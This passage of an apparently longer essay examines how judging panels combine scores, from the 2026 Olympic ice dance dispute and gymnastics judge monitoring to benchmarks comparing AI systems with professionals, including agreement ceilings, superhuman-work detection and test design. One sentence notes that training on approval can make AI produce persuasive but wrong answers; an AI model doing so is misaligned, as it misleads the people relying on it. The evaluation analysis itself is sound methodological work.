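| 8 | 133.26 | 136.95 | United States by 3.69 |
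| 9 | 138.49 | 135.23 | France by 3.26 |

Five of the nine judges preferred the Americans, but the four who preferred the French did so by larger margins on average, so the winner depends on the rule used to combine the judges' scores.

| Rule | France | United States | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official trimmed means | 135.64 | 134.67 | France |
| Plain mean of the judges' totals | 135.09 | 134.38 | France |
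| Median of the judges' totals | 134.40 | 135.23 | United States |
| Majority of judges | 4 judges | 5 judges | United States |

The majority was the narrowest possible. Judge 4 preferred the Americans by about 0.02 points, and a single grade on the couples' spin was worth 0.56 points. If Judge 4 had given the French spin one grade higher, five judges would have preferred France. Under a rule like skating's old one, Judge 4's preference would have counted as much as Judge 1's preference of almost eight points.

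Judge 1 was Jezabel Dabouis of France. Newsday (2026) reported that the Americans would have won the gold medal if her score had been removed entirely. If only her free dance marks were removed, the official method would put the Americans ahead in the free dance by about 0.09 points, too little to overcome France's 0.46-point lead from the rhythm dance. Newsday's claim therefore depends on removing her rhythm dance marks too, which also strongly favoured the French couple.

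Removing only the French judge is not a neutral correction, because the panel also had an American judge. *2026 Olympics* (2026), a discussion on the Golden Skate forum, identifies Judge 5 as Janis Engel of the United States, who scored the Americans 4.10 points above the French. With both judges removed, France still leads on the plain mean, 134.97 to 134.57, although four of the remaining seven judges preferred the Americans.

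The French and American judges each favoured their compatriots, as skating judges tend to do, but nationality can't explain all the disagreement. Judges 3 and 8 came from neither country, yet Judge 3 preferred France by 4.28 points and Judge 8 preferred the United States by 3.69.

The ISU stood by the result, saying that a range of scores was normal and that it had "full confidence in the scores given", according to Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026). It pointed out that the system usually drops the highest and lowest scores for each element and averages the rest, and that a committee reviews the officials' work. By then nearly 17,000 people had signed a petition asking for an investigation.

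Trimming did little to limit Dabouis's influence. Only one of her 24 marks for the two couples, a 9.50 for the Americans' presentation, was the sole highest or lowest. When she and five colleagues all gave a lift +5, for example, dropping one +5 left five others in the average. Removing her marks changes the difference between the couples by 0.87 points on the plain mean and by 1.06 points under the official method. Trimming limits the effect of a single extreme mark, but it can leave in a slight bias that runs through almost all of a judge's marks.

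This doesn't prove that Dabouis was biased or that the wrong couple won. If her large preference reflected something she saw in the skating, it was right to use a mean, which takes the size of the preference into account, but a median would have been safer if the preference reflected loyalty. We can't tell which from the marks, so a federation has to choose its rule before the competition, based on which kind of error it more wants to avoid.

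In October 2026 the ISU was preparing to discuss whether to let skaters challenge judges' marks, according to Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026). *The New Head of Officials Promises Quality, Consistency* (Kellar, 2026) covers plans by Emilie Billow, the ISU's first Head of Officials, to educate judges and hold them to account. Appeals could correct a plainly wrong mark, but they would not help when each mark is defensible and the winner depends on how the marks are combined.

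### The same choice in tests of AI

Researchers who compare AI with professionals face a similar choice between a mean score, a win rate and a majority preference. Suppose three lawyers mark an AI system's memo and a human's memo out of 10. Two give the system's memo an 8 and the human's a 7. The third finds that the system relied on a decision that a higher court has overturned, and gives its memo a 2 and the human's a 7.

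The human's memo has the higher mean score, 7 to 6, but two of the three lawyers prefer the system's memo, giving it a win rate of 67%. The mean is the better guide here because the third lawyer knows something the others missed. If she had given the system a 2 only because she dislikes AI, the majority would have been the better guide.

A system's win rate also depends on whether researchers count individual judgements or majority votes. Suppose that each judge has a 60% chance of preferring the system on every task, independently of the other judges. The system wins 60% of the individual judgements. If researchers instead count the tasks on which most judges preferred it, its win rate is 65% with three judges, 68% with five and 73% with nine. A company could therefore raise its reported win rate just by using larger panels, without any change in the judges' opinions.

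Taking a majority vote doesn't change the win rate if the variation comes from the tasks rather than the judges. If every judge prefers the system on the same 60% of tasks, a panel of any size will give it a 60% win rate. Readers therefore need to know whether a win rate is a share of judgements or of tasks, and how often the judges disagreed.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, show how divided a panel of professionals can be. They had two groups of five designers compare posters, logos and other images made by four AI systems, on criteria including typography and colour. The table compares the designers' votes with those expected from five people tossing coins.

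| Vote on a pair of images | Designers | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

The designers agreed more than chance would predict, so they had some taste in common. But on nearly half the pairs, the result would have been different if one designer in the majority had changed her mind. If a report gives only the majority's choice, readers can't tell these pairs from the unanimous ones.

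With three or more contestants, majority votes may not produce a ranking. Suppose one judge ranks three works A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the panel's preferences form a cycle even though each judge is consistent. Zhu and colleagues found such cycles in 6% to 15% of the design tasks, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random rankings. They concluded that the designers shared a weak common taste and did not belong to rival camps.

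Ranking by average mark never produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because numbers can always be put in order. But a judge who uses the whole scale has more influence on the average than one who gives only 7s and 8s.

### Agreeing with the panel better than its members do

Developers also use panels to test AI systems as judges, by checking how closely a system's scores match the human scores. The results can sound superhuman. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that, in subjective fields, well-prompted AI judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another.

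Some of these comparisons are uneven. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with the average of 16 experts' scores, but compared the experts with one another in pairs. This favored the AI judge, because an average of 16 people's scores contains much less random error than one person's scores and is therefore easier to agree with.

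Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, worked out how much difference this makes. He treats each human mark as a true score plus a random error, and defines reliability as the true score's share of the variance in the marks. If r₁ is the reliability of one person's marks and r_Y that of the panel's average, the expected correlations are

- between two people: r₁
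- between the panel's average and a program that makes errors as large as one person's: √(r₁ × r_Y)
- between the panel's average and a program that always gives the true score: √r_Y

Suppose that true scores and one person's errors have the same variance, and that the panel has two members. Then r₁ is 0.5, r_Y is 0.67, and the three correlations are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.82. A program whose errors are as large as one person's correlates more strongly with the panel (0.58) than the panel's members correlate with each other (0.50).

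An automated scorer can agree with the average of two people's marks more closely than the two people agree with each other, so human agreement is not the "practical ceiling" that *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls it. In one of Uto's simulations with very noisy marks, agreement between two people was 0.48, while a program that always gave the true score agreed with their average at about 0.80. A program that agreed with the average at 0.60 would have exceeded human agreement and still been well short of a perfect scorer.

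A comparison can also be unfair to the AI. Zhu and colleagues report a single designer's agreement with the panel as 0.741. But their formula compares each designer with a majority that includes her own vote, which inflates the figure. Comparing her with only the other four designers, and counting a 2–2 tie as half an agreement, reduces it to about 0.60. Their own small model, trained on the designers' choices, scored 0.611, so it was roughly level with a single designer, although it had seemed far behind.

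### A constant guess and a pause counter

Even a program that ignores the work it is scoring can beat a human on some measures of agreement. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people scored 1,200 figures from computer science papers on a scale of 1 to 10. The best AI method came within one point of the average human score for 93.4% of the figures, while two humans came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time.

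However, a program that gave every figure 8.13, the average for the whole set, would have come within one point of the human average 87.9% of the time. Its average error would have been 0.565 points, while a single human's average distance from the other judges was 0.70. The program can't tell a good figure from a bad one. It would have had the smaller error because most published figures are about equally good, so their average scores varied less than the judges' opinions of any one figure. Deng and colleagues warned that the 93.4% and the 71.5% measure different things, and that matching the average does not make a system superhuman at checking captions.

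A program that gives every work the same score won't do well on a correlation, because it has to put the works in roughly the right order. But a program can do that without understanding what it is judging. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) scored 130 short recordings of people speaking English as a second language. About 80 trained judges had marked each recording, and Uehara compared each judge with the average of the others, which is a fair test.

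| Scorer | Rank correlation with the average fluency mark |
|---|---|
| Median human judge | 0.73 |
| Five measures of the recording | 0.764 |
| The five measures combined with a language model | 0.818 |
| Best human judge | 0.88 |

The combined program agreed with the average more closely than 81% of the judges did. Even without a language model, the five measures agreed with the average more closely than the median judge did. Four of them cover the speed of speech and its pauses, and the fifth is the speech-recognition software's confidence score for the words.

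Speed and pauses are part of fluency, so these measures are a reasonable way to assess it. But they also correlated at 0.686 with the judges' average marks for logic, even though none of them measures anything about the argument. Better speakers tend to be both more fluent and more logical. Once Uehara controlled for the judges' overall marks, the correlation with logic became slightly negative (−0.17). Such a program would probably give high marks to a learner who spoke nonsense quickly. Uehara claims only that the combined program does the job of one trained judge, not that it matches the whole panel.

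### Would a perfect judge come first?

A program can also agree with a panel because it shares the panel's mistakes. Uto assumes that judges' errors are unrelated and defines the true score as the average that a population of judges would give, so a taste that all the judges share counts as part of the true score. That is reasonable when the judges' response is the measure of success, as with a comedy audience, but not when the judges are estimating something they could all get wrong.

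We can use the panel from the start of this section to see what difference this makes. Suppose the actual quality of the memos has a variance of 1. Each judge's error also has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from a taste that all the judges share and 0.7 is personal. Nine judges mark the memos, and four scorers who are not on the panel try to match the judges' average mark.

| Scorer | Correlation with the panel's average | Correlation with actual quality |
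|---|---|---|
| Another human judge | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Program that misses part of the quality | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Perfect judge of quality | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Perfect imitator of the judges' shared view | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The second scorer applies the judges' shared taste without random error, but it misses the part of quality that accounts for 40% of the variance, such as whether the memo's legal sources are still valid. Its consistency and match with the judges' taste are enough to make it agree with the panel better than another human would, even though it is worse at recognising good memos.

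The imitator is better than a single human judge because it avoids the random errors that people make, so replacing one judge with it would improve the marks. But it also scores well above the perfect judge, who disagrees with the panel whenever the panel's taste leads to a wrong mark. A test that treats the panel's average as the right answer counts each of those disagreements as a mistake, so it can't identify a judge who is better than the panel.

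### How many people is an AI judge worth?

It is more informative to report how many people's average would match the panel as well as the program does. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbots' answers, GPT-5's ratings matched the panel's average better than those of 29 of the 36 participants, but only about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants. The averages of larger groups came much closer to the panel's.

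Averaging the scores of several AI judges helped only slightly. The researchers suspected that AI systems are less independent of one another than people are. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found that AI judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with humans. The best AI judge was as close to the human judges as another human was on task quality, but much further away on two more subjective criteria.

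If the errors of nine AI judges have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their scores lowers the error variance only from 1 to 0.82, and adding more such judges could not lower it below 0.8. Averaging the scores of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would lower it to 0.53, if each person's errors were no larger than an AI judge's.

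## Can judges recognise work they could not do themselves?

The members of a panel may all make the same mistake because none of them knows enough to avoid it. The danger is greatest when the work is supposed to be better than anything they could produce. The argument for this worry has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A judge's mark is evidence only of differences that the judge can detect.
2. Work beyond human level may differ from good human work in ways that no human judge can detect.
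3. Judges may therefore overlook the superiority of such work, or mark it as an error.

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to illustrate the problem. If grandmasters had started grading the moves of chess programs in 1970, their grades would have ranked the programs well for decades. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because grandmasters don't always play the winning move. A program that played exactly like a grandmaster would have received full marks, while a stronger one would have lost marks for every good move the grandmasters didn't understand.

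### What a judge can detect

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it rules out less than it seems to. People can detect a difference they can't explain, as when they laugh harder at one joke than another. If the jokes are only meant to make them laugh, they can judge them fully without explaining the difference.

Judges can also detect quality indirectly. A patient who can't check a diagnosis may notice that the doctor asked careful questions, and careful doctors are more often right. These signs are less trustworthy in work done by AI, because training on people's approval can produce persuasive answers that are wrong.

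Individual judges don't have to be reliable either. If judges pick the better of two works 55% of the time, 1,000 independent comparisons will usually be enough to show that one side is ahead, but no number of comparisons will help if they pick it only 50% of the time. The argument therefore holds only for differences that judges can't detect at all, or that they regularly mistake for faults.

### Checking can be easier than doing

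Judges can recognise some kinds of work they could not do themselves, but not others. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 could take two dozen divisions. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication, so a person who could never have found the factors can still be certain that they are right.

Some work gets harder to check as it gets better. Huyen points out that most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's maths, but few can spot one in PhD-level maths. Anyone can reject a gibberish summary of a book, but they may have to read the book to check a coherent one.

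Sports judges can notice faults in performances they could not match, but having performed the skill themselves may help. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) describes an experiment in which gymnastics judges marked videos of a single skill. Pizzera compared their marks with reference scores based on detailed video analysis and experts' ratings from slow-motion replays. Judges who could perform the skill were more accurate, and this ability explained 26% of the variation in judging scores. Adding their experience as judges or their general experience as gymnasts did not improve the prediction.

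Another experiment in Pizzera's review separated experience of playing football from experience of watching it by including fans who used wheelchairs. Referees and skilled players were best at telling real fouls from dives, while the fans were no better than novices.

But the benefit doesn't always appear. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) includes a later experiment in which 35 gymnastics judges marked vaults. Judges with higher qualifications were more accurate, but those with personal experience of the skill did no better than those without it. The judges compared in these studies may also differ in other ways. For example, those who can still perform a beam skill are probably younger than those who can't. Being able to do the work seems to help some judges, but they don't need that ability to judge it.

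Even experts miss many errors. In *Judging the judges' performance in rhythmic gymnastics*, international, national and novice judges watched two routines by groups of five gymnasts. The international judges did best, but reported only about 40% of the true errors. Five gymnasts are hard to watch at once, so judges might catch more errors in an individual routine.

A judge who misses faults can still rank performances correctly. Suppose one routine has 20 faults worth 0.1 points each and a better one has 10. A judge who notices 40% of the faults in both will deduct 0.8 and 0.4 points on average, so the better routine leads by 0.4 points instead of 1.0. But if it is better only because it avoids faults that the judge never notices, its lead disappears. The second premise depends on there being faults that judges never notice, and a low detection rate alone doesn't prove that there are any.

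Judges' blind spots are hard to find because researchers usually have to compare judges with other judges. In *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 49 aerobic gymnastics judges scored three-second clips. Three international judges outside this group set the marks that counted as correct, and the researchers used only clips on which all three agreed. Judges with international qualifications, who averaged 14.5 years' experience, matched these marks more often than national judges, who averaged two years. The gap was 8 percentage points for execution and 10 for difficulty. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the international judges' lead may partly reflect conventions they shared with the three who set the marks.

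Comparing judges with their panel's median has the same limit, since a judge whose mark differs from the others may be the only one who is right. Asking more senior judges may not solve this. Mercier and Heiniger found that FIG's hand-picked reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary panel members.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Experts in theoretical physics have already marked better work as wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. The study asked for numerical answers that were hard to guess and compared them with the specialists' own solutions.

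OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. A closer check with the specialists who wrote the solutions revealed subtle errors in those solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every one of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

Without that second look, Astra would have lost marks for being more accurate than the experts. But the episode counts against the strongest form of the worry, because specialists who had not found the right answers could still recognise their mistakes once a conflicting number gave them a reason to look.

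Judges of open-ended work seldom get a warning as clear as two different values for the same physical quantity, which can't both be right. Two different legal strategies may both be reasonable, so a lawyer who wrongly prefers the weaker one has no reason, from the comparison alone, to recheck her choice.

Even in physics, comparing answers reveals an error only when the answers differ. Independent mistakes would rarely lead to the same number, but a specialist and an AI system could both rely on the same faulty formula. Some specialists had also used AI tools to solve their problems. Questions can be flawed too. Two problems left a convention unspecified, so Chandra and colleagues allowed for the different choices that systems had made. Astra failed only one problem, which no other system solved either. It involved some play on the terms in the question.

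### Contests, outcomes and proofs

In chess, direct contests remove the need for a judge to assess a stronger player's skill. According to Manheim, a grandmaster playing against a program couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly superior. Games between programs made it possible to measure the difference, and they showed that programs did not become far better than the best humans until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Such contests need some link to human players, or they rank the programs only against each other. They also need a rule that determines the winner, which most professional work lacks.

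Researchers can check a medical diagnosis by waiting for the outcome. Suppose radiologists find cancer in 40 patients' scans, and a system flags those patients plus ten in whom no radiologist can see cancer. Researchers who used the radiologists' readings as the answer key would count a fifth of the system's alarms as false. But if doctors diagnose cancer in those ten patients a year later, the alarms were correct and the radiologists had missed a fifth of the cancers. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to check. Researchers would have to plan the follow-up in advance and include patients whom the radiologists had cleared.

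Treatment is harder to assess this way, because doctors who reject a system's advice never see how following it would have turned out. Manheim goes too far in concluding that we couldn't tell at all whether the advice was better, since a trial could randomly assign patients to the system's plan or the doctor's. But the doctors would have to agree to give treatments they believed were wrong.

Outcomes can also show that a system is better without showing how much better. Manheim says self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. Because the cars keep to the speed limit, their record can't show whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

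Computer-checked proofs give the firmest confirmation, because a program checks every step and nobody has to be a better mathematician than the AI that wrote the proof to know that it is valid. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, for which OpenAI released a formal proof. Formal checking can also expose human mistakes. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* mentions a researcher who translated a published physics result into Lean, a language for such proofs, and found an error in the original.

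Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, describe the limits of formal proof. Many tasks can't be put into a formal language, and translating even an ordinary mathematical argument can take more work than writing it. The formal statement may also differ from the problem people meant to solve. Marro and colleagues also argue that if AI writes proofs too long for people to inspect, people must trust the AI. This point is weaker than the others because a reader has to trust the checking program and the formal statement, not the AI that wrote the proof.

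### Answers that survive criticism

Marro and colleagues designed Critique-Resilient Benchmarking for work that people can't check as a whole. An answer counts as correct unless an opponent convincingly refutes it, and people check only the error the opponent alleges.

Suppose an AI system gives a 50-page argument that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. An opponent replies that when n is 40, the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A person can check that claim in a minute and reject the argument without reading it. The procedure has five steps:

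1. One system writes a question and answers it. If another system shows that the question is unclear or the author's answer is wrong, the organisers discard the question.
2. A second system answers the question. If it can't, it loses.
3. The question's author either accepts the answer, in which case the answer stands, or alleges a specific fault and gives evidence for it.
4. The two systems may debate the alleged fault, with up to five turns each.
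5. Systems that were not involved vote on whether the fault is real. If they are not unanimous, a person decides after reading the claim, the evidence and the debate.

The researchers tried this with eight AI models in 44 areas of mathematics. The resulting ranking resembled the models' rankings on three mathematics competitions, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. The method therefore works reasonably well within the range of ability that ordinary tests with answer keys can still measure.

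To imitate a judge who is much weaker than the contestants, Marro and colleagues also had each model decide the disputes that had gone to people. GPT-3.5, by far the worst at answering the questions, agreed with the people's decisions 93% of the time. This supports the idea that specific claims are easier to check than whole solutions. But the people were allowed to use AI tools, so their decisions were not fully independent of AI models' output.

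The rankings also hardly changed when models replaced people as the final judges, but this is less impressive because people had decided only 44 disputes about answers, out of 1,897 results in the ranking.

The method's main weakness is that a wrong answer can stand because nobody noticed the error. Of the 1,226 answers that stood, 1,201 stood because the question's author accepted them, so neither the voting models nor a person examined them. If the author and the answering system made the same mistake, the wrong answer stood.

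The share of wrong answers among those that stand depends on how good the critics are. Let w be the share of all answers that are wrong and d the share of wrong answers that critics refute. If critics never defeat a correct answer, then

share of standing answers that are wrong = w(1 − d) / (1 − wd)

If 20% of answers are wrong and critics refute 90% of those, 2.4% of the answers that remain are wrong. If critics refute only half, the figure is 11%. The results don't show which errors critics missed, so researchers would have to plant known errors to estimate d, the share of wrong answers that critics refute. That share could fall as systems improve, because their remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

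Critics can also defeat a correct answer. In the experiment, the voting models unanimously upheld 566 challenges without human input. If they all made the same mistake, they could have rejected an answer better than their own, which is the problem the method was meant to solve. An answer also loses if a critic successfully argues that it leaves out too many steps to be verified. This rule is sensible, but it could penalise an excellent proof that was too brief for its critics.

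No humans answered the questions, so the experiment can't show whether any model was better than people. Marro and colleagues also limit the method to subjects in which a small piece of evidence can prove an answer wrong, which rules out judging whether a short story is dull.

### When an overall impression is still needed

The table sorts tasks by whether people can confirm superior work without relying on a judge's overall impression.

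| Task | Can they confirm it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Yes | A program checks every step |
| Playing chess | Yes | The system plays strong opponents |
| Reducing a computer system's energy use | Yes | Engineers measure the energy saved |
| Finding cancer on a scan | Yes, but slowly | Researchers follow the patients |
| Solving a physics problem | Usually | Experts trace any disagreement to its source |
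| Writing a long informal proof | Partly | Critics look for specific errors |
| Writing a legal memo | Partly | Lawyers check its sources and facts |
| Writing a literary short story | Mostly no | Readers give their overall response |

Professional work often includes some parts that people can check and others that they can only judge. If a system advises a company to settle a lawsuit, an accountant can recalculate the likely costs, and a lawyer can confirm that every case the system cites is still valid. These checks work equally well whether the system is worse or better than the people doing them.

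Three lawyers' votes would not show whether settling was the best choice. The lawyers might reject the advice because it is bad, or because it rests on a pattern across thousands of cases that none of them has noticed, and their votes would be the same either way. To find out, researchers would need to compare results across many similar lawsuits, some in which companies followed the system's advice and some in which they followed the lawyers'.

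## How can a judged comparison be made stronger?

Suppose a company announces that its AI system writes better legal memos than lawyers. For each of 50 questions, it paid one lawyer to write a memo, and other lawyers preferred the system's version 62% of the time. The claim may be true, but the lawyers may have written in a hurry, and the judges may have recognised the system's style or missed its errors. With 50 questions, the margin of error is also about 14 points, which is more than the 12 points between 62% and an even split.

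An independent group repeats the test with a stricter protocol:

1. The organisers publish the claim before anyone writes a memo. It says that specialists in English commercial property law will prefer the system's memos to those of experienced practitioners in more than half of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. They also name the version of the system and allow it one attempt per question. The company can't then change the baseline, or the way ties count, after seeing the scores.
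2. Law firms supply 400 questions from recent files that the company has never seen. A separate group of lawyers grades their difficulty, because easy questions could produce a ceiling effect.
3. For each question, two practitioners picked at random from a large pool write memos, and so does one of four top performers. With only one human memo per question, a weak one would help the system in every comparison.
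4. The lawyers earn their normal fees and a bonus for each comparison they win, so they have a reason to do their best. They get the same files, legal database and word limit as the system, and a realistic deadline.
5. A program puts every memo into the same template without changing its words, so that fonts and logos can't reveal the author or win votes.
6. Three lawyers who wrote none of the memos rank the four memos on each question and mark each out of 100. Every judge sees them in a different random order and submits her marks before seeing anyone else's. This balances order effects and prevents copying.
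7. After submitting, each judge says which memo she thinks AI wrote. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time, so a much higher rate means that blinding has failed.
8. Other people score accuracy, difficulty and presentation separately, so that a good layout can't raise a memo's mark for accuracy.
9. Some questions concern points on which a court will soon rule. The organisers later compare the memos' predictions with the rulings, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' competence.

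The lawyers in this test are not allowed to use AI, because the claim is about lawyers' own work. A firm deciding whether to buy the system would want a test that lets them use it. The organisers report the rule along with the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use.

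The organisers can't tell from judges' guesses about authorship alone whether the judges were biased. To measure bias directly, they vary the labels on the same memos, as Haverals and Martin did with Queneau's stories. They randomly label the memos in extra pairs "AI" and "lawyer", show them to a separate group of judges, and warn these judges that the labels may be wrong. This takes several hundred verdicts. With 200 under each labelling, the measured effect of the labels has a margin of error of about 10 points.

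Difficulty needs a separate score because contestants who answer the same question can still attempt different things. One legal memo may address the strongest argument against the client, while another leaves that argument out and makes no mistakes. As in gymnastics, one group of scorers can give credit for the difficulty of what each memo attempts. Two research lawyers can check its legal sources and reasoning, and a few property managers, as typical clients, can rate how easy it is to use.

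### Comparing the experts with one another

Three of the four memos on each question are by humans, so the judges' rankings also show how often one lawyer's memo beats another's. This human-against-human control uses the same judges, questions and conditions as the main comparison, and the judges don't know which pairs belong to it.

A control in which the judges compare top lawyers with ordinary ones tests whether they can see differences in quality. If they preferred the top lawyers only 51% of the time, either those lawyers were no better or the judges couldn't tell the difference. A 50% win rate for the AI system would then be weak evidence that it had matched the lawyers it was compared with.

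The control also provides a human win rate to compare with the system's. In the invented results below, each top performer answered 100 of the 400 questions.

| Top performer | Her win rate against ordinary lawyers | System's win rate against the same lawyers | System's win rate against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 70% | 45% |
| B | 66% | 72% | 57% |
| C | 63% | 69% | 56% |
| D | 58% | 71% | 64% |

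To count as superhuman, a system needs a better record than the best expert against the same opponents, and it should also beat that expert directly. The system here beat ordinary lawyers about 70% of the time, but lawyer A, the best expert, beat them 74% of the time on her questions, and the system lost to her more often than it won. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so the four-point gap could be due to chance. The system may be as good as A, but the data don't show that it is better.

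The organisers must choose the top performers before the main test. They could have 24 strong candidates each answer ten questions in a qualifying round, and take the best four. They must ignore the scores from that round, because the winners were probably lucky as well as good. If all 24 were equally good and each had 30 independent comparisons, the highest win rate would typically be about 68%. A system would have trouble beating that rate even if it were better than all of them.

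### Judging the judges

FIG checks its own judges with a marking score, which Mercier and Heiniger designed. It compares each mark with a control score, the best available estimate of what the performance deserved, and divides the difference by the error expected from a typical judge:

marking score = √(average of [(mark − control score) / expected error]²)

The division matters because judges usually make smaller errors on better routines. Scoring a men's routine 0.3 points too high is an ordinary error if the routine is worth 7.0, but a very large one if it is worth 9.5.

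The same calculation works for legal memos if a pilot study has shown how much judges' marks usually vary. Here is one judge's record on three memos.

| Control score | Judge's mark | Expected error | Difference / expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 68 | 8 | 1.0 |
| 75 | 72 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 90 | 96 | 4 | 1.5 |

The squares of the last column are 1, 0.25 and 2.25. They average 1.17, and the square root of that is 1.08. A perfect judge would score 0 and a typical one about 1, so this judge is close to typical. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an error of 0 and an error of 2 give a score of 1.41, while two errors of 1 give a score of 1.

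The marking score also helps to find suspicious marks. FIG's program flags a mark if it differs from the control score by more than twice the expected error multiplied by the judge's marking score. A very accurate judge with a score of 0.5 is therefore flagged when she is out by more than one expected error, while an erratic judge with a score of 1.5 can be out by three. This makes it harder for an accurate judge to help a friend unnoticed. The rule flags about 5% of marks, and many of those are honest mistakes. FIG's simpler rule in aerobic gymnastics triggers a review when the highest and lowest marks differ by 1.0 or more, but the gap doesn't show which judge was wrong.

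The marking score depends on the control score, which during a competition is usually the panel's median. Suppose two lawyers give a memo 85 and 83, and a third gives it 40 because she has found that it relies on an overturned decision. With a median of 83 and an expected error of 5, her marking score is −8.6, and the organisers might dismiss the only judge who noticed the problem. The score is also relative, so a panel of equally bad judges would look normal.

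Mercier and Heiniger recommend using careful video review to get better control scores, but warn that reviewers may be biased if they know the judges or have seen their marks. In the memo test, the research lawyers who check accuracy can set control scores for a sample of memos without seeing the panel's marks. The organisers can also give every judge a sound memo and a copy altered to cite an overturned decision. A judge who gives both versions the same mark has missed the fault, even if the rest of the panel agrees with that mark.

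### Strict and lenient judges

To FIG, a judge who is always too strict is a poor judge, even if she ranks the gymnasts correctly, because she isn't applying the Code of Points. In a test that compares a system's memos with lawyers' memos, constant strictness matters only when judges see different proportions of the two.

Suppose judge A gives the system's memo 84 and judge B gives a lawyer's memo 76, so the system seems to lead by 8 points. Both judges also scored a third memo, which A gave 80 and B gave 70. If A is always 10 points more generous than B, B's 76 would be an 86 from A, and the lawyer leads by 2.

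Statistical models of judge severity make this correction for a whole panel at once:

mark = quality of the memo + leniency of the judge + random error

The software finds the values of quality and leniency that best fit all the marks. It needs enough memos that more than one judge has marked. If random errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, an estimate of the difference in leniency between judges A and B from a single shared memo has a standard deviation of 8.5 points, almost as large as the difference itself. Twenty shared memos reduce that to 1.9. A related method, the many-facet Rasch model, models the odds of receiving a higher mark and can include each question's difficulty.

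These models estimate only how judges differ from one another, so they can't correct for a taste that all the judges share. The basic model also assumes that each judge is equally lenient towards all the work, so researchers who suspect favouritism have to add a term for each judge's preference for AI or human work.

### How many questions?

If each question gives one independent verdict and there are no ties, the 95% margin of error for a win rate p on n questions is

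1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When the win rate is near 50%, 220 questions give a margin of error of 6.6 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires 385 questions, and reducing it to 3 points requires 1,068.

A test with a 5-point margin of error will often miss a 5-point lead. If the system's true win rate is 55%, a test with 385 questions will show a statistically significant lead only about half the time. To detect the lead 80% of the time, the organisers would need about 780 questions.

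A verdict on a new task adds more information than another verdict on a task already judged. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons for each system covered only 220 tasks, with nine verdicts on each. The margin of error around a 50% win rate would be 2.2 points if all the verdicts were independent, and 6.6 points if the nine verdicts on each task always matched. GDPval's judges agreed 71% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 between two verdicts on the same task if wins are evenly split and there are no ties. With that correlation, the margin is about 4.6 points.

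### More questions or more judges?

The best number of judges per question depends on what each costs. Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' verdicts on the same question. With N questions and K judges for each, the variance of a win rate near 50% is

0.25 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K] / N

If memos were free, the best test would have one judge per question and as many questions as possible. But a lawyer's memo might cost £1,500, and an hour of a judge's time £200. The table shows what £500,000 would buy in a simple test, assuming one lawyer's memo per question and a ρ of 0.42.

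| Judges per question | Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294 | ±5.7 points |
| 3 | 238 | ±5.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | ±5.1 points |
| 10 | 142 | ±5.7 points |

Three judges give the smallest margin here, although five would be almost as good and would show more clearly where lawyers disagree.

Researchers working on a related problem recommend larger panels. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated tests that score two AI systems against people's judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic. They spread budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings across different numbers of items and raters. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell the systems apart on at least one measure, usually with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that more items help most when researchers want to know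 whether a system matches the majority, while more raters help when they want the full range of opinion.

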